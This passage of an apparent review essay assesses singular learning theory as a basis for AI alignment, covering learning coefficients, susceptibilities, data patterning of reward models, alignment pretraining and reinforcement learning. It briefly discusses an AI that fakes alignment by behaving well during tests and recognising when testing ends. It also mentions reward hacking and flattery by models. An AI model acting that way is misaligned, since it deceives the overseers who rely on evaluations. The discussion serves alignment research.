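The argument also requires aligned behaviour to have the higher λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend this by arguing that human values involve many contingent rules and exceptions, but they do not measure λ for any aligned or misaligned model.

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023) shows why their reason is not enough. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a function is for a particular network, and a function that is easy to describe can have a high λ. Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree, where the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more weights. Skalse claims that λ is lower for x⁴ than for simpler functions that fit the same data. This is not quite right, because once the data determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients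 adds 1/2 to λ, whatever its value. Murfet was also unsure about this example but agreed that suitable models exist. He accepted Skalse's main point, that SLT does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data.

So a long list of moral exceptions might add little to λ in a network that has already learned about human values from ordinary text. A model that pretends to be aligned may even be more complex than an aligned one, since it has to behave as if aligned during tests and also recognise when the tests are over. But a crude rule such as always pleasing the user could be simpler than either. Which of these is simplest may differ from one network to another, and it can't be inferred from general claims about how complex human values are.

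### Is trial and error enough?

Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors respond to two rival views. The first is that engineers can align future systems by trial and error, as they have aligned earlier ones. Trial and error has a strong record. Machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of how structure leads to generalisation, and Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors themselves call fine-tuning and RLHF "surprisingly effective". If alignment depends on data, engineers can also simply try better data. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* recommends including many clearly marked examples of aligned behaviour in a model's first round of training, and then prompting for that behaviour.

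Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of steam engines. Engineers built the early ones by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people, and making the engines safe came to require thermodynamics. Hoogland describes an 1817 boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich that killed ten people. A House of Commons committee responded by recommending safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before the theory was developed.

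The first remedies were therefore practical, which favours the rival view. Nuclear power supports the authors' case better, because nobody could run a modern reactor safely without nuclear physics. Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because the failures were obvious and local, and they could change the next boiler. They could not learn the same way from an AI system that passes its tests and then causes irreversible harm. The historical reply is persuasive only if such failures are likely.

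The position paper's title states that alignment "requires" this understanding. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), a follow-up based on that paper, claims only that fundamental progress "may be necessary" if researchers are not already on track to solve alignment, and concedes that it would not guarantee safety on its own.

### Is understanding out of reach?

The other rival view is that nobody will understand large networks well enough for that understanding to make them safe. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves expect learned programs to be messy, often more like collections of partial programs and heuristics than ordinary software. A researcher could explain most of such a network and still miss the part that matters in an emergency. If so, it would be better to work on policy and on guardrails around deployed systems, which do not depend on knowing what happens inside.

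Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors mainly reply that interpretability has already made progress. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler components, have found recognisable concepts in large language models. They also suggest that larger models may be easier to interpret, because extra capacity could let them learn simpler representations that many models share. These points answer the claim that networks are completely opaque, but they do not show that researchers can understand networks well enough for safety, which the co-authors admit may "quite plausibly" be intractable.

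Partial understanding can still be useful. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces losses of safety in fine-tuned models to individual training examples. Many of these examples use a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer, which the dataset marks as the better one. Training on the corrected data improved safety and performance. Engineers who rely on trial and error could use the same tool without a general theory of how data shapes structure.

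## The proposed research programme and how far it has got

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose two lines of research. The first, "learning to read", means giving interpretability a mathematical basis, connecting its tools for finding structure inside a network to a rigorous theory of generalisation. The second, "learning to write", or patterning, means knowing which patterns a training set contains and how each one affects the model. The long-term aim is to program behaviour directly rather than indirectly. They add that the theory must cover reinforcement learning.

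Colleagues have done most of the work since then. Pepin Lehalleur did not co-write any of the four main papers described below, one on reading, two on writing and one on reinforcement learning. Murfet co-wrote all four, and George Wang, another of the position paper's authors, co-wrote three.

### Measuring how a network responds to its data

Physicists study the inside of a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how the magnetisation changes. They call the rate of change a susceptibility. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks. They change the data slightly and measure the response of one chosen part of the network, such as an attention head, which carries information forward from earlier words in a text.

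The calculation begins by holding all the other weights at their trained values. Let φ(*w*) be the rise in the loss as the weights of the chosen part move away from theirs. Averaged over the posterior near the trained weights, φ is closely related to the learning coefficient of that part alone. Next, mix a small share *h* of another dataset, such as computer code, into the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes:

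χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/d*h*, at *h* = 0,

where β is an inverse temperature that sets how strongly the posterior favours low loss.

Nobody has to retrain the network to find χ, because it equals a covariance under the original posterior:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here ΔL(*w*) is the loss on the new dataset minus the loss on the original one. Mixing in new data lowers the posterior probability of settings that do badly on it. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. For example, suppose the part has a single weight *w*, with a loss of *w*² on the original data and 3*w*² on the new data. Then φ = *w*² and ΔL = 2*w*² rise together, so χ is negative, which means the new data constrain the weight more tightly.

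In practice, Baker and colleagues run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics around the trained weights, record φ and ΔL at each draw, and compute their covariance. Replacing the new dataset with a single token (a word or piece of a word) in its context gives a susceptibility for that token. A dataset's susceptibility is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities.

After subtracting each head's average, one can interpret the sign. A negative value means that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, as one would expect if the head helps to predict that token. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive value, which they call suppression, means that changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss, perhaps because the head favours a different continuation. Other researchers have found neurons that directly raise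 or lower the probability of particular words, but a preliminary comparison showed no simple relation between those neurons' effects and expression or suppression. The labels therefore describe a statistical pattern and do not establish a mechanism.

### Finding the induction heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made one table per layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation between tokens.

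| Principal component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The dominant component is nearly uniform across heads, but the second separates them into two groups. When a text contains "the cat" and later "the", a language model can predict "cat" by finding the earlier "the" and copying what followed it. Earlier work had shown that five heads in the test network do this: two induction heads in the second layer and three supporting heads in the first. All five have positive values in the second component, and the other eleven have negative ones. The same separation appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined.

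That consistency makes it unlikely that the second component is noise, though it accounts for less than 2% of the variance. But the researchers already knew which heads to look for. A harder test is to find structure that nobody has described. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) makes some progress on this with Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Grouping tokens by their susceptibilities gave 510 clusters, from prepositions to Python syntax. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the approach beyond language.

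### A check from outside the group

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the theory's geometry with direct experiments on a larger model, Pythia-1B. They first used interventions, such as deleting a part's output, to identify a circuit that matches brackets. They then measured how tightly the data constrain each of the model's 144 parts at 154 points in training.

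Changes in the curvature of the loss tracked changes in a part's causal importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so curvature gives only limited help in locating a particular mechanism. A count of constrained directions, the measure closest to the LLC, was more specific to each part, but it did not track the growth of a circuit part that had already formed.

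Ji and colleagues also object to the usual sampling method. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Keeping the weights close enough to their starting values to prevent this made the result depend only on the prior. Susceptibility estimates use the same kind of sampler, so they may have the same problem. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation.

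### Turning the calculation round

If susceptibilities predict how a change in data will affect a network, one can also start from the desired effect and solve for the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ. To first order, and ignoring constant factors, a small change d*h* in the data changes a set of internal measurements by

dμ = χ d*h*.

They choose dμ, then compute d*h* = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This is the smallest change in the data that should have the chosen effect, or come closest to it if no change can achieve it exactly.

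They first applied this to the induction heads of the 3-million-parameter network. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks with each setting. Induction heads hardly formed at 0. They formed sooner at 2 and 4, and networks trained at 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. Someone who already understood induction might have guessed this intervention without the theory.

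A second experiment is closer to the alignment argument. Small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. The training data left out every string like "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or comparing the two totals, and only testing it on the omitted strings would show which rule it had learned.

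When the rules have equal losses, they differ only in the λ log n term of Watanabe's formula. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would make one rule more complex than the other. They used susceptibilities to identify "almost nested" strings, which would be correct without the two extra closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so adding more of them gives the network no evidence about which rule is intended. Adding them nevertheless raised the estimated LLC for networks that checked nesting, while barely changing it for networks that counted parentheses.

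Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each dataset. On the original data, mean accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310; most networks counted and some checked nesting. With extra "almost nested" strings, mean accuracy fell to 0.004 and all 100 networks counted. A different addition to the data, meant to make counting more complex, raised mean accuracy to 0.497.

This is good evidence for two of the position paper's premises. Networks with equal training loss generalised differently, and a change in the data altered which solution they learned. But the addition that favoured nesting was predicted to raise the LLC of the counting rule, and it lowered the LLC of both rules, with a larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order approximation to hold.

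### Patterning a reward model

The largest application so far is to reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers and then score new answers during RLHF. They tend to give higher scores to long and elaborately formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a model with 9 billion parameters by keeping the same training pairs but weighting them differently.

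Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct on its Easy split and incorrect on its Hard split. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the loss on each split, then solved for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers before training again.

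| Accuracy (%) | Original weights | Patterned weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The new model relied less on style, but it was no more accurate overall. Weighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the susceptibilities captured more than a preference for short answers. Neither benchmark is a fully independent check, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings. The changes in weight were well outside the range where the linear theory holds, so the method's success is an empirical result that the theory does not guarantee.

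A serious side effect was that accuracy on the Easy split fell by 44.1 points for harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Setting it back to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13.3 points without losing any of the gain on Hard.

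Training data attribution means finding the training examples responsible for a behaviour. A standard tool, the influence function, estimates how one training example affects the loss on a test example. Baker and colleagues show that the Bayesian version is a susceptibility in which φ is the loss on the test example. Kreer and colleagues developed this version for neural networks in 2025. A more detailed target, with fifteen measurements instead of three, also avoided most of the fall on harmless questions. However, the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

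Simpler methods remain competitive with patterning. Estimating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs and needs no training, has gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with a different reward model. Better data can raise scores more than either method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million curated preference pairs scores 93.5% on Hard. Patterning is most useful where new data are scarce or where someone needs to know why a change in the data had a particular effect.

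### Better alignment scores without a theory

The strongest recent evidence for working empirically comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI. They supplemented some of the training data with synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act well. These documents made up about 1% of the text. In the test, a model in the role of an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

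The added documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. For scenarios drawn from sources that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the data helped less, cutting the share from 45% to 31% on the main questions. The benefit of the added documents lasted through later fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Scores on general ability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

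Tice and colleagues got this result without using learning coefficients or susceptibilities. They had a plausible idea about the data and enough computing power to test it directly, and the idea worked. Their result supports the position paper's premise that data matter, but it weakens the case that engineers need a theory of internal structure before they can make progress.

The result does not answer the argument about assurance, since choosing the better of two written options is different from acting well over a long task. Unexpectedly, models trained on extra documents about *misaligned* AI were less misaligned after fine-tuning than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove later. A good theory of how training data shapes a model's structure would have to explain when that happens.

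### When the agent helps to make the data

The usual theorems of SLT assume independent samples from one fixed distribution, so they do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where changing the agent changes what it experiences next. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret G(*w*), the gap between the reward an agent can expect and the best available. To use experience that another version of the agent collected, they weight each sequence of actions by how likely the agent under study is to produce it relative to that other version, so a sequence that is twice as likely counts double.

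They prove that the resulting posterior follows a version of Watanabe's formula, with nG + λ log n in place of nL + λ log n. As with loss, the posterior can therefore favour a simpler policy over a better one until there is enough data. The proof requires that no possible sequence of events does better than the best expected result from its starting point. This holds if actions have fixed outcomes and the model can represent an optimal policy, but the requirement excludes many settings that involve chance. The theorem also allows the policy to change, but it takes the sequence of policies as given. In actual training, each policy depends on data generated by earlier ones, so the theory does not cover part of the feedback raised as a concern in the position paper.

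Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a suitable path, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while complexity rose. Across 25 trained agents, the average LLC estimates for the three stages were about 28, 126 and 329.

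This example fits the alignment argument better than the regression experiment, where the simpler solution generalised well. If training stopped at the middle stage, the agent would head for the corner, a simpler behaviour than its designer wanted and one that earns less reward. More training fixed the problem here, although with some combinations of settings agents skipped the middle stage. Elliott and colleagues cite the position paper for the general argument and leave open how their posterior relates to stochastic gradient descent.

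### Larger models and the choice of target

The 9-billion-parameter reward model is the largest in these studies for which anyone computed susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues reused the training-pair weights derived from it for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, and accuracy on Hard rose by 13.6 points. For an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. Interventions worked out on a small model may therefore carry over to a larger one in the same family, which would save much of the computation, but there is less reason to expect them to work on models from other families.

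People chose the target in all the patterning experiments. This was easy for style, because a benchmark could vary an answer's style while keeping its content the same. Wang and colleagues expect flattery and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, to be harder to separate from real quality. Resolution concedes in its launch post that SLT as a whole has the same limit, in that it may supply the "knobs" but not their settings. The organisation looks to scalable oversight for the settings, since that field aims to provide reliable training signals even as models approach superintelligence.
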